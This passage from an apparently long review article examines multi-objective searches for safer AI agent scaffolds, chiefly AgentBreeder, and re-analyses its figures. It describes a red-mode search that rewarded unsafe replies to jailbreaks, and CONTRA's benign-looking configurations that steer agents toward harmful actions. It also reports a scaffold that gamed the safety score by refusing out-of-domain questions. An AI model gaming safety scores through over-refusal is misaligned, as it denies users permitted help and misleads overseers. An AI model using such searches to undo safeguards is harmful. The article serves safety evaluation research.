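Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. If the task comes first and any gap of up to 0.15 counts as a tie, A and B tie on the task, and B wins on safety. B and C also tie on the task, and C wins on safety. But A beats C on the task, because their gap is 0.25. Measuring the tolerance from the best task score avoids the circle. With the same tolerance, every candidate must score at least 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 on the task. Only A and B do, and B is the safer of the two.

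### Worst-case objectives

All these rules treat a candidate's safety as a fixed number, usually an average over a fixed set of tests. A worst-case objective instead uses the strongest attack on each design:

maximise T(x) + η · min over a of S(x, a)

Here a ranges over the attacks the rules allow, S(x, a) is the safety score under attack a, and η is the weight on safety. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) uses this form with η = 1, for an attacker who takes over one agent in a team. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a design and the attacker then responds to it.

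Suppose each safety score in the example is an average over ten attacks. C blocks nine of them every time and the tenth never, which gives an average of 0.90. Each of the other candidates has the same score against all ten attacks. With η = 1, the worst-case values are 1.20 for A, 1.28 for B, 0.55 for C and 1.15 for D, so B wins. If the objective used averages instead, C would win with 1.45.

No program can try every attack, so the minimum covers only the attacks it found, and a weak attacker makes a design look safer than it is. With few trials per attack, however, the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, which can make a design look less safe than it is. Because the objective is still a weighted sum, enough task success can outweigh poor worst-case safety.

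### Choosing parents and choosing the deployed agent

A search chooses many parents but usually only one agent to deploy, and the two choices can follow different rules. A parent only needs to contain something worth reusing, while a deployed agent must be acceptable as it stands. If the search applied a task floor of 0.60 throughout, it would discard C along with whatever made it safe, even though a later design might have added that part to A. Applying the floor only at the end would still prevent C from being deployed, but the search may evaluate many designs that nobody would deploy.

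*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of which attempts to keep from the choice of which to build on. The method improves an agent's instructions for a single user request. It makes seven complete attempts and scores each for task success, the quality of the steps taken, and safety. It keeps every attempt on the Pareto front. For each objective, it then uses the best-scoring attempt as the parent of a new one. When the objective is safety or step quality, the parent's task score must also be within a set tolerance of the best task score.

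For deployment, Jiang and colleagues compare each candidate with the starting agent, x₀:

T(x) ≥ T(x₀) − ε_T and S(x) ≥ S(x₀) − ε_S

The two ε values are the losses the designer will accept, and they are zero in the main experiments. The program then ranks the candidates that pass in lexicographic order, with step quality first, safety second and the task last. If no new candidate passes, it returns the starting agent. If D were the starting agent in the four-candidate example, A would fail on safety and C on the task, leaving B as the only improvement.

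Other searches also change their selection rule at the end. Rosser and Foerster choose parents from Pareto fronts, without weighting the scores, but define their "best" scaffold as the one with the highest sum of scores, after excluding scaffolds that gamed the safety score. Of the four candidates, C has the highest sum and would be selected.

### Who sets the weights and thresholds

Every rule except Pareto dominance needs someone to set a weight, a limit or an order of priority. In these papers the researchers usually choose these, often using a simple default such as equal weights. But the effect of equal weights depends on how hard the tests are, so they are not neutral. If a tougher set of attacks cut every safety score in the example by 60%, an equally weighted sum would select A instead of C, even though the agents had not changed.

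A threshold such as "handles at least 55% of these requests safely" is easier to discuss with people outside the research team because its meaning is direct. It also depends on which requests are in the test. Whoever is responsible for deployment probably knows best how serious a failure would be. If the search returns several trade-offs, as Sinha and colleagues do with their five prompts, that person can decide after seeing what is achievable. Yu and colleagues advise against leaving the trade-off to the language model that edits the harness, because its compromises would be implicit and unstable.

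Some designers keep certain safeguards out of the trade-off. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, for example, puts the isolated test environments, the limits on network access and the scan for cheating in code that the search cannot edit.

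## How did AgentBreeder search for safer scaffolds, and what did it find?

In its safety-seeking version, called blue mode, AgentBreeder searches for scaffolds that do well on both a benchmark that tests knowledge or reading and a benchmark of jailbreak prompts. Rosser and Foerster ran blue mode three times. In two runs, the scaffold they selected as the best overall handled about 85% of the jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 41% for the safest hand-written design. In the third run, the selected scaffold handled only 49% safely. That run also produced a scaffold that scored 95%, but it refused questions outside its own subject, and they excluded it.

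Rosser and Foerster first presented AgentBreeder in a workshop talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, the same year.

### The search, step by step

Each run starts from the seven hand-written scaffolds that Hu and colleagues used. Three are chain-of-thought, debate and role assignment. The other four are self-consistency, which runs chain-of-thought several times and takes the most common answer; self-refinement, which has the model criticise and revise its own work; step-back abstraction, which first asks the model for the general principle behind a question; and quality-diversity, which collects several different answers before settling on one. GPT-4o mini answers the questions in these scaffolds and in every later one.

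The program then repeats the same cycle for 20 generations:

1. It scores the newest scaffolds on the task benchmark and the safety benchmark.
2. It turns each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. It uses these numbers to sort the whole population into clusters of similar scaffolds.
4. It finds the Pareto front of each cluster and pools the fronts into one group of possible parents.
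5. The meta-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes ten new scaffolds, each based on one or two parents drawn at random from that group.

The program never deletes a scaffold, so a run ends with the 7 seeds and 200 new designs, and an early design can still become a parent in the last generation.

The clustering keeps one successful family of designs from taking over. Each scaffold starts in its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the closest clusters until the remaining ones are farther apart than a set threshold, here 0.7. A much lower threshold would leave nearly every scaffold alone in its cluster and eligible to be a parent, so the scores would hardly matter, while a much higher one would leave a few designs to supply all the parents. The distances depend only on each scaffold's name and code, so two scaffolds that behave identically can land in different clusters if their prompts use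 different words. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, nevertheless describes the clusters as behavioural niches.

Claude creates new scaffolds either by mutation, changing one parent's code according to a short instruction, or by crossover, combining two parents. Mutation is twice as likely, because Rosser and Foerster found that this ratio made the search converge faster. Claude then revises its proposal twice and has up to three attempts to repair code that crashes.

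The mutation instructions come from a hand-written list of 25. Eighteen are meant to improve answers, ranging from restating the question before answering to simulating predators and prey among the agents. The other seven are meant to improve safety. For example, one adds an agent that oversees ethics, and another makes the agents check each other's answers against ethical guidelines. If every instruction is equally likely, about 37 of the 200 new scaffolds in a run come directly from a safety instruction. Crossovers can then pass the safety features on to other scaffolds.

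One safety instruction is to add a fail-safe that "returns a default output if unethical behavior or harmful patterns are detected". This gives the search a ready-made way to refuse, but its value depends on what the detector flags. The agent becomes safer if the detector recognises harmful requests. An agent whose detector flags anything unfamiliar would score at least as well on jailbreak prompts, but it would also refuse many harmless questions.

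The paper prints the code of one discovered scaffold, called Optimized-Hierarchical-Expert-Panel. Experts in physics, biology and chemistry each analyse the question, a devil's advocate challenges each analysis, and each expert then gives a final answer. A "synthesis expert" combines the discussion, and a validator returns the result. None of the agents has a safety role. Four of the scaffold's eleven model calls per question have no effect on the result, because the code never posts the experts' final answers or the synthesis to the shared transcript. The validator therefore works only from the analyses and the challenges. AgentBreeder's objective does not include cost, so it does not penalise these wasted calls.

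### How the program scores a candidate

AgentBreeder measures the task score on a balanced sample of questions to make small improvements easier to see. Before a run, a chain-of-thought agent answers 1,000 validation questions. AgentBreeder then scores later scaffolds on samples that are half "positive" and half "negative", which presumably means questions that this agent got right and questions it got wrong.

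Balanced sampling works well for MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, where chain-of-thought answers about 80% of questions correctly. If a new scaffold solves a tenth of the questions that chain-of-thought misses and does equally well on the rest, its score rises by 2 points on a random sample and 5 on a balanced one. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 points for the random sample and 5 for the balanced one, so balancing doubles the improvement relative to the standard error.

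For GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, balancing has the opposite effect. Chain-of-thought gets only 31% of those questions right, so a balanced sample contains fewer hard questions than a random one, and the same improvement adds 5 points instead of almost 7. The split is also less meaningful because GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone yields 25%. If the agent either knew an answer or guessed at random, nearly three quarters of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

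The safety score comes from SaladData's jailbreak prompts. Rosser and Foerster say in their conference slides that they chose this set because it covers six kinds of attack and its prompts are known to draw harmful replies from the base model. The seeds score only 18 to 41, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Because the prompts are jailbreaks, the scores are weak evidence of how an agent handles ordinary harmful requests, which are usually easier for a model to refuse.

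The LLM judge grades each reply by answering yes/no questions from Claude's constitution. Narrow questions probably make the grades more consistent than a general request to rate safety would, but the grades still depend on how the judge reads each reply. Rosser and Foerster don't describe checking their judge against human labels. Nöther and colleagues did this for the safety judge in their MaMa search and found close agreement on 50 episodes (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

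With only 100 prompts per scaffold and 200 scaffolds in a run, some scaffolds will look ten or more points safer than they are by chance. This affects AgentBreeder less than a search that always builds on the single best candidate, because AgentBreeder draws parents from many clusters.

### Rebuilding the headline figure

The abstract reports a 79.4% average uplift in safety "while maintaining or improving capability scores". The table below gives the test results behind that claim, each from 250 held-out questions. The first row for each run shows the best result from any seed in each column, so its three numbers come from different seeds. The last column is accuracy on TruthfulQA, which Rosser and Foerster used to measure helpfulness.

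| Run | Scaffold | Task | Safety | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Best seed in each column | 78.0 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| DROP | Highest task score | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Highest safety score, also selected | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Best seed in each column | 81.6 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | Highest task score | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | Highest safety score, also selected | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
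| GPQA | Best seed in each column | 32.4 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | Highest task score | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Highest safety score, excluded | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA | Selected | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The 79.4% is the average relative gain of the three selected scaffolds over the safest seed, step-back abstraction, which scored 40.8:

- DROP: 86.0 / 40.8 − 1 = 110.8%
- MMLU: 84.4 / 40.8 − 1 = 106.9%
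- GPQA: 49.2 / 40.8 − 1 = 20.6%

The gains are 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4 percentage points, or 32.4 on average. The DROP and MMLU gains are far too large to be sampling error, but the GPQA gain could be. Combining the two reported margins of error puts the GPQA gain at 8.4 points, plus or minus about 8.8, so the selected GPQA scaffold may be no safer than the best seed.

The baseline is the safest of the seven seeds, which is above their average of 28.4, but it may still be too low because some seeds score much higher in the paper's other tests. Role assignment scores 18.0 here, but its score in the reversed-scoring test converts to 53.6. One of the unnamed seeds in the task-only comparison scored 55.6 on 500 questions. Against a baseline of 55.6, the DROP and MMLU gains would shrink to 55% and 52%, the selected GPQA scaffold would be 12% worse than the seed, and the average uplift would be 32%.

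AgentBreeder's task-only runs offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of seed. The safety-seeking runs scored higher on safety than these runs by 46.6 points on DROP, 26.4 on MMLU and 5.4 on GPQA. The large gains on DROP and MMLU therefore appear in every comparison, although their size varies, and the GPQA gain is small or absent in all of them.

### Did the safer scaffolds keep their task scores?

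On DROP, a reading test, the selected scaffold scored 62.0, compared with 78.0 for the best seed. Six of the seven seeds scored higher than the selected scaffold, and the seventh, self-refinement, scored 61.4. The 16-point gap between the selected scaffold and the best seed is well outside the margins of error, which are about four to five points for each score.

Some of the loss could come from the wording of the replies. DROP uses the F1 score, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, so an added justification or caution lowers the score even when the answer is right. One of the seven safety instructions tells agents to justify their decisions. The published scores don't distinguish this effect from real mistakes.

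Another scaffold from the DROP run did maintain its task score. It reached 79.0 on DROP, 46.4 on safety and 88.0 on TruthfulQA, slightly better than the best seed on all three. But its safety gain over the safest seed is only 5.6 points, or 14%. If this scaffold replaced the selected one in the headline calculation, the average uplift would fall from 79.4% to 47%. The large safety gain and the maintained capability on DROP therefore came from different scaffolds.

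The paper also reports a gain of up to 21.0% on GPQA, which comes from the scaffold with the highest task score. It scored 39.2, compared with 32.4 for the best seed. The selected scaffold scored 36.8, a gain of 13.6%, or 4.4 points. Both differences are within the combined margins of error. The highest-scoring scaffold would also have been a poor choice for general use, because it answered only 57.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly.

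The MMLU run comes closest to the abstract's description. Its selected scaffold scored 84.0 on MMLU, 2.4 points above the best seed, and more than doubled the best seed's safety score. However, it scored 76.0 on TruthfulQA, where every seed scored at least 85. It lost some capability, because it gave worse answers to harmless questions even though its MMLU score rose.

### What happened to the Pareto fronts

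Hypervolume is the area of score space that a front dominates. It measures the discovered scaffolds as a set, so it doesn't require selecting one of them. The values below are calculated from the test scores, with the origin as the reference point. For the discovered scaffolds, they include only the two or three designs per run whose scores appear in the table above, so the full fronts may be larger.

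| Run | Seeds | Discovered scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.308 | 0.612 |
| MMLU | 0.330 | 0.715 |
| GPQA | 0.130 | 0.339 |

All three runs at least doubled or nearly doubled the hypervolume of the seeds. On GPQA, however, almost two thirds of the increase comes from the scaffold that refused questions. Without it, the hypervolume would be 0.204. The selected GPQA scaffold adds nothing to the hypervolume, because the scaffold with the highest task score beats it on both the task and safety. On the test set, the only reason to prefer the selected scaffold is its TruthfulQA score, which the search did not use.

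### The scaffold that refused questions outside its domain

The excluded scaffold scored 95.2 on safety, the highest result in any of the three runs. Its GPQA score was 31.2, the same as chain-of-thought's. The search used only these two kinds of score, so it could not distinguish this scaffold from an ordinary science agent that resisted almost every jailbreak.

The scaffold had learned to decline questions outside its domain. GPQA contains only biology, physics and chemistry, so this habit did not lower its score there. Most jailbreak prompts fall outside those subjects, and the judge counted the refusals as safe, so the scaffold could be rated safe on them without telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

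Rosser and Foerster used TruthfulQA to catch the problem. Its questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and most people would consider them harmless. All seven seeds answered between 85% and 87% of them correctly, while the refusing scaffold answered 49.6% correctly. If it was as accurate as the seeds when it answered, it must have refused about 42% of the questions. In their slides, Rosser and Foerster write that they added a refusal metric because some scaffolds "reward hacked", or gamed, the safety objective.

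They then excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best design from each run, which changed the winner on GPQA. The scaffold they selected there had task, safety and TruthfulQA scores adding up to 172.8. The refusing scaffold's added up to 176.0, so it would have won on the sum alone, even with helpfulness included. The exclusion also lowered the headline average uplift, which would have been 117% with the refusing scaffold as the GPQA winner.

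However, the refusing scaffold was excluded only after the search. During the run, it could serve as a parent whenever it was on its cluster's Pareto front, which its high safety score made likely. Some of the search's 200 attempts may therefore have produced designs that inherited the same shortcut. Scoring helpfulness in every generation would have made the search more likely to drop those designs, but it would have required more questions per scaffold.

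### How well does TruthfulQA measure helpfulness?

The refusing scaffold failed TruthfulQA so clearly that the result served as a warning. TruthfulQA's questions differ from those in the task benchmark, so an agent that handles only one subject will do badly. Each question also has a right answer, so a refusal earns no credit when answers are scored for accuracy.

TruthfulQA is much weaker as a measure of general helpfulness. Lin and colleagues built it in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, so a low score can mean that an agent refused, believed a myth or garbled its answer. For example, the GPQA scaffold with the highest task score got 57.6 on TruthfulQA, nearly as low as the refusing scaffold, but handled only 52.0% of jailbreak prompts safely. It gave unsafe replies to almost half of those prompts, so it wasn't refusing everything unfamiliar, and at least part of its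 low TruthfulQA score probably has another cause.

The format of a test can produce such failures too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. A scaffold that mishandles a format can score that much lower without being less willing to help. Counting refusals directly would avoid some of this confusion, but the results depend on the counting method. Replacing an LLM judge with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

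TruthfulQA also rarely tests for a common kind of excessive caution: refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. An agent could refuse every question containing the word "kill" and still get a normal TruthfulQA score. XSTest and OR-Bench, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* used alongside TruthfulQA, test specifically for this behavior. AgentBreeder's evaluation included neither, so the DROP scaffold's good TruthfulQA score of 83.6 does not rule out over-refusal.

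### Limits of the evidence

Rosser and Foerster ran the safety-seeking search once per task benchmark. Their confidence intervals show how much a scaffold's score might change with a different set of 250 questions, but not how much the result might change if the search were rerun. Every generation involves random parents, random instructions and new code from Claude, so a second GPQA run might find a good scaffold or only scaffolds that refuse to answer. One run per benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the gap between GPQA and the other two reflects the benchmarks or chance.

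The held-out safety prompts came from the same benchmark as the prompts used in the search and contained the same kinds of attack. Results on them show that the scaffolds didn't memorise particular prompts, but not that they can resist new kinds of attack. Jailbreaks are often sensitive to exact wording, and many AgentBreeder scaffolds restate a question or pass it through several agents before answering. That alone could break an attack designed for a plain chat with the model, even if the scaffold is no better at judging harm. It might also explain why some scaffolds from Hu and colleagues' search, which had no safety objective, scored well on the same prompts. An attacker who knew the scaffold could rewrite the prompt so that it still worked after these steps.

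The agents also had little opportunity to do harm, because the benchmarks only ask for text. Rosser and Foerster motivate their work with agents that browse the web and act for a user, such as OpenAI's Operator, but a safety score of 86.0 measures replies to questions and doesn't directly show what an agent would do with access to someone's email. The paper lists agents' interactions with tools as future work and describes its experiments as a proof of concept.

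Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o mini was small and cheap even then. The newest models are far more capable. Rosser and Foerster saw smaller gains over the seed scaffolds than Hu and colleagues had found with older models. They suggest this is because newer models reason well without a scaffold and may have seen some benchmark questions in training. A current model might gain less safety from a scaffold if it refuses most of these jailbreaks unaided, or more if it follows the scaffold's safety instructions more reliably.

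### How later work has used the results

No one appears to have published a replication of the safety-seeking runs, and later papers mostly cite the headline claims without re-examining them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* repeats the 79.4% figure as evidence that scaffold design is important for safety. Its own experiment, with 60,112 scored responses from six models, found that a hand-written multi-agent scaffold lowered measured safety by only 0.8 points on average. The two results are compatible because that experiment tested one fixed multi-agent design on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and flattery, while AgentBreeder picked whichever of 200 designs did best on jailbreaks. The comparison suggests that adding agents alone has little effect on safety, and that AgentBreeder's gains depend on what it selected for.

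*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) repeats another conclusion of the AgentBreeder paper, that searching for capability and safety together converges better than searching for capability alone. Rosser and Foerster base this on the task-only runs. In the safety-seeking runs, the scaffolds with the highest task scores beat the best seeds by 1.0 points on DROP, 3.6 on MMLU and 6.8 on GPQA. In the task-only runs, the differences were 1.9, −0.2 and 1.8 points. The safety-seeking search did better on two benchmarks and worse on one, but each score has a margin of error of three to six points and each setting was run only once, which is too little evidence to establish a general advantage. It's also unclear why a score for resisting jailbreaks would help a search find better ways to answer science questions.

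Two later searches that score safety, Nöther and colleagues' MaMa and *Evolution Under Fire*, do not discuss AgentBreeder as related work. Nöther and colleagues call the safety of automatically designed agents "largely unexplored". *Evolution Under Fire* also ran its main experiment on GPT-4o mini, but it tested prompt injection on agents with tools, so its results can't confirm or contradict AgentBreeder's.

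The three safety-seeking runs and their final tests cost Rosser and Foerster about $600, or roughly a dollar per scaffold, with $500 going to GPT-4o mini and $100 to Claude. At the same prices, repeating each run five times would cost about $3,000 and would show how often the search finds a safer agent and how often it finds one that refuses.

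## What happened when the search rewarded unsafe answers?

Rosser and Foerster also ran AgentBreeder with the safety score reversed, so that unsafe answers earned points. In this "red" mode, the most harmful scaffold they found gave unsafe replies to 81.6% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 76.8% for the plain chain-of-thought seed. That difference could be due to chance. The scaffold with the best task score in the same run gave unsafe replies to only 26.0%.

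### How the run worked

The task was DROP, the reading test. The harm score used the same SaladData prompts as the safety-seeking runs, but each unsafe reply earned a point. The clusters, Pareto fronts and two models stayed the same. Rosser and Foerster ran this search once, for ten generations instead of 20, and it cost about $115. If each generation added ten scaffolds, as in the other runs, the search produced about 100.

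Rosser and Foerster removed the seven safety instructions from the list of possible mutations and kept the 18 that aim at better answers. Claude, the meta-agent, therefore tried to write better question-answering agents, and the program picked parents from those with the best combinations of task success and harm. Any increase in harm had to come from side effects of the mutations, which the selection rule then favoured. Someone who reviewed only the mutation instructions would have found no request for harm.

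### A designer with the wrong reward

Rosser and Foerster intend the run to model someone who adds a scaffold to improve task performance and unknowingly exposes weaknesses in the underlying model. But someone who cares only about task performance would leave safety out of the score, as in AgentBreeder's task-only runs, where safety mostly drifted upwards. Rewarding unsafe answers pushes the search towards unsafe scaffolds much more strongly than leaving safety out does.

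The run fits the first description better than the second. Someone who cares only about task performance would leave safety out of the score, as in AgentBreeder's task-only runs, where safety mostly drifted upwards. Rewarding unsafe answers pushes the search toward unsafe agents much more strongly. A company could still do this by accident if it rewarded its agent for fulfilling requests, counted every refusal as a failure, and had some harmful requests in its test set. On those requests, its score would work much like the reversed one.

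### Are unsafe scaffolds easier to find?

The table gives the test results, each from 250 held-out questions. A higher harm score means more unsafe replies. The 95% margins of error are about four to five points for the task scores and five to six for the harm scores.

| Scaffold | Task (DROP) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Self-consistency | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Self-refinement | 62.6 | 71.6 |
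| Debate | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Step-back abstraction | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Role assignment | 73.1 | 46.4 |
| Discovered: highest task score | 75.0 | 26.0 |
| Discovered: highest harm score, also selected | 67.7 | 81.6 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, because the search beat every seed on harm by at least 6.25% in half as many generations as the safety-seeking runs. That figure is relative, and the lead over chain-of-thought is 4.8 percentage points, which is within the combined margin of error of about 6.8. The comparison also sets the best of about 100 new designs against the best of seven seeds, and the best of the larger group would usually come out ahead even if the search did nothing to improve the designs.

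The two runs also had different starting points. SaladData's prompts already drew unsafe answers from most of the seeds, so the red run began near the top of its scale. It raised the highest harm score from 76.8 to 81.6, about a fifth of the distance to 100. On the same task, the safety-seeking run raised the highest safety score from 40.8 to 86.0, about three quarters of the distance. The safety-seeking run also had twice as many generations and instructions written to help it, which makes the comparison unfair to the red run. A proper test would give both searches equal budgets and equivalent instructions, and use prompts on which the seeds score near 50%.

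The red search barely improved on the hand-written designs when both objectives are considered together. The selected scaffold's two scores add up to 149.3, compared with 148.5 for the quality-diversity seed. The two discovered scaffolds have a hypervolume of 0.571, compared with 0.573 for the seeds. By contrast, the hypervolume roughly doubled in the safety-seeking run on DROP.

Rosser and Foerster also suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's resistance to attack than to strengthen it. Testing this requires a score for the model with no scaffold, which the table lacks. The closest substitute is chain-of-thought, which makes a single call. The other six seeds all have lower harm scores than chain-of-thought. In the safety-seeking experiment, which scored the same seeds for safety instead of harm, four of the six were less safe than chain-of-thought and two were safer.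 Neither result establishes a general tendency.

Later work gives the suggestion some support, at least for older models. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with hand-built teams on harmful tasks in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a coding environment. In the part that varied how GPT-4o agents divided the work, the team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 11 of 18 comparisons, fewer in five and the same number in two. Several of the differences are tiny. In the desktop test, which had only 44 harmful tasks, the lowest and highest rates differ by three tasks.

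The model matters at least as much. Hagag and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks, but Qwen3-VL's rate on the browser tasks rose from 9% to 40% when they split the work between two specialists. The same scaffold can even move two models in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that a scaffold that splits a question into parts and merges the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of resistance to flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. AgentBreeder's red run used only GPT-4o mini, so it can't show how scaffolding affects models in general.

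### Can strong task performance hide unsafe behaviour?

The second conclusion, as Rosser and Foerster put it in their conference slides, is that "unsafe behaviour can hide behind strong capability." Their evidence is the selected scaffold's task score of 67.7, close to the seeds' average of 68.4. That score is ordinary and about seven points below the best seed's, so anyone choosing by task score alone would have passed over this scaffold.

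Other rows of the table support the conclusion better. The quality-diversity seed and the most capable discovered scaffold have almost identical task scores on DROP (74.9 and 75.0) but very different harm scores (73.6 and 26.0). Across the seven seeds, the correlation between task and harm scores is about −0.04, although seven points are too few to rule out a real relationship.

These results also conflict with the abstract, which describes weak scaffolds "emerging concurrently with capability optimization". The most capable design in the run had the lowest harm score of all nine in the table, 20 points below the lowest seed. The search kept it for its task score alone, even though the red objective penalised its low harm score. If the reversed score is an exact mirror of the ordinary one, this scaffold would score 74.0 for safety, compared with 46.4 for the most capable scaffold from the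 DROP run that rewarded safety. Such a reversal would be easier to explain if chance, rather than the safety term, largely determined how safe the most capable design turned out to be.

Hagag and colleagues tested the same idea more cleanly, because their single agent started from a low rate of harm. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10 as a single agent and 38 when a coordinator divided the work between two specialists. On 42 harmless tasks, the single agent completed 39 and the coordinated version 40. Another arrangement, in which the coordinator approved one action at a time, completed 3 harmful tasks and 39 harmless ones. All three would therefore score about the same on a benchmark of ordinary work. This is stronger evidence than the red run that task scores are a poor guide to misuse, though it comes from designs written by people, not found by a search.

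### One seed with two very different scores

The reversed test is also a check on AgentBreeder's safety measure, because a scaffold's safety and harm scores should add up to about 100 if every reply is either safe or unsafe. In the table, the implied safety score is 100 minus the harm score.

| Seed | Safety, measured directly | Safety implied by the harm score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 29.2 | 23.2 | −6.0 |
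| Self-consistency | 22.8 | 29.2 | +6.4 |
| Self-refinement | 26.0 | 28.4 | +2.4 |
| Debate | 36.4 | 44.0 | +7.6 |
| Step-back abstraction | 40.8 | 42.0 | +1.2 |
| Quality-diversity | 25.8 | 26.4 | +0.6 |
| Role assignment | 18.0 | 53.6 | +35.6 |

For six of the seven seeds, the difference is within the combined margin of error of seven to nine points. For the seventh, role assignment, it is more than four times the margin. Role assignment is the least safe seed on one test and the safest on the other.

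One explanation is that some replies earned no points under either rule. The seed's two scores add up to only 64.4, so this would have to be true of about 36% of replies, perhaps because the scaffold crashed or returned something the judge couldn't grade. The scaffold or the code that ran it may also have changed between the two experiments, or one of the tables may contain a copying error. There is some evidence that the higher figure is real, because one of the three unnamed seeds in the task-only experiment scored 55.6 for safety. No seed scored above 40.8 in the safety-seeking experiment, so that seed's score must have differed by at least 14.8 points between the two. Running role assignment again and publishing the individual replies would probably cost a few dollars and show which explanation is right.

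The discrepancy affects the claims about the red run. A seed safety score of 18.0 implies a harm score of 82.0, slightly above the 81.6 of the most harmful discovered scaffold, so by that figure the search did not beat every seed.

It also makes the discovered scaffolds' scores harder to trust. A 36-point change is nearly as large as the gains of about 45 points in AgentBreeder's two successful safety-seeking runs. The paper reports each discovered scaffold's score under only one of the two rules. If ungraded replies are the cause, a low harm score doesn't guarantee a high safety score. The scaffold that scored 26.0 might have refused most harmful requests, or it might have returned broken answers to many of them. The red run had no helpfulness test to help tell these apart. Scoring every final scaffold under both rules would expose the problem, because the two scores wouldn't add up to the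 maximum score.

Even a repeatable safety score may not predict other kinds of safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.251, where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the study advises against basing a deployment decision on one combined number.

### Finding weak designs before deployment

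Rosser and Foerster propose that AI companies run a red search on each new model before release. The developer doesn't know which scaffolds customers will build, but a search can try a hundred of them for about the price of the DROP run. The most useful result would be an ordinary-looking design that makes the model much less safe, because the developer could study why it fails and strengthen the model. One confirmed example is enough for this, even if unsafe designs are rare.

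The published run doesn't yet show that the search is worth running. Testing the seven seeds alone would have shown that the model gave unsafe replies to up to 77% of these prompts. A better trial would use requests that the model normally refuses, so that a harmful scaffold would stand out. A search that found nothing would still be weak evidence of safety, since it covers only a small part of the possible designs and depends on the judge's grades. A company that has already chosen its scaffold needs the search less, because it can test that scaffold directly.

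*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) applied a similar idea to personal assistants, which users customise with settings and add-on skills. It searched for configurations that look harmless but lead an agent to take harmful actions, and found at least one for 75.1% of the 473 popular skills tested. The tools were simulated, so no action had real effects. Unlike AgentBreeder's red run, this search aimed at specific harmful outcomes from the start. A separate LLM judge that read the successful configurations rated 91.8% of them as benign, which supports the case for testing how an agent behaves.

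### Dual use and the licence

A program that finds weak designs can also help someone who wants to exploit them. Rosser and Foerster acknowledge that others could misuse red mode to develop harmful scaffolds. They respond that publication allows safety testing before deployment, and they believe the defensive benefits outweigh the risks. Nöther and colleagues make a similar argument for CONTRA. They add that people can create the dangerous configurations without malicious intent, so the risk exists whether or not anyone publishes the research. They planned to tell the skill repository's maintainers before releasing their results.

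The weak results of AgentBreeder's red run strengthen the case for publication. Its most harmful scaffold was barely more harmful than chain-of-thought, a well-known technique, so releasing it gives an attacker little new. This argument is weaker for future searches, which could start from a model that resists most attacks and find designs that undo that resistance. Even then, withholding red mode would offer limited protection, because anyone with the code for a safety-seeking search can reverse the score.

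The paper gives conflicting licences for its code. In the required NeurIPS checklist, the answer on access to code lists an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The answer on safeguards against misuse lists a non-commercial licence. A non-commercial licence would be a weak safeguard, since people who intend harm are unlikely to respect it. It could also keep AI companies from using the code for the release testing that Rosser and Foerster recommend, unless they got separate permission.

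## Which way of combining safety and task success works best?

No rule for combining the two scores has clearly beaten the others. Two studies from 2026 gave several rules the same search budget. In one, the scaffold from a Tchebycheff search produced working, secure code on 23 of 30 tasks, compared with 21 for a weighted sum. In the other, keeping a Pareto archive gave better travel-planning agents than a weighted sum, but several of the confidence intervals overlap. In both studies, other parts of the search affected the results more than the rule did.

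### How Harmony Harness evolves a coding scaffold

Harmony Harness, by Yu and colleagues, evolves whole coding scaffolds. Gemini 3.6 Flash is both the meta-agent and the model inside the scaffold. The tasks come from two benchmarks. In SecRepoBench, the agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project, and its code has to remove a known vulnerability. In BaxBench, it writes the whole server side of a web application. The main measure on both is joint success, the share of tasks on which the code passes its functional tests and withstands the exploit.

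The search has a subproblem for each set of weights on function and security, with five in one SecRepoBench run and six in one BaxBench run. Every generation, each subproblem goes through the same steps:

1. The meta-agent reads logs of the scaffold's failures and writes a diagnosis. It looks at security failures if the subproblem favours security, and at failed functional tests if it favours function. It must quote the logs, and a program checks that the quotation is genuine.
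2. The meta-agent edits the scaffold to fix the fault it diagnosed.
3. A program checks that the new scaffold still loads and runs. If not, the meta-agent gets one chance to repair it.
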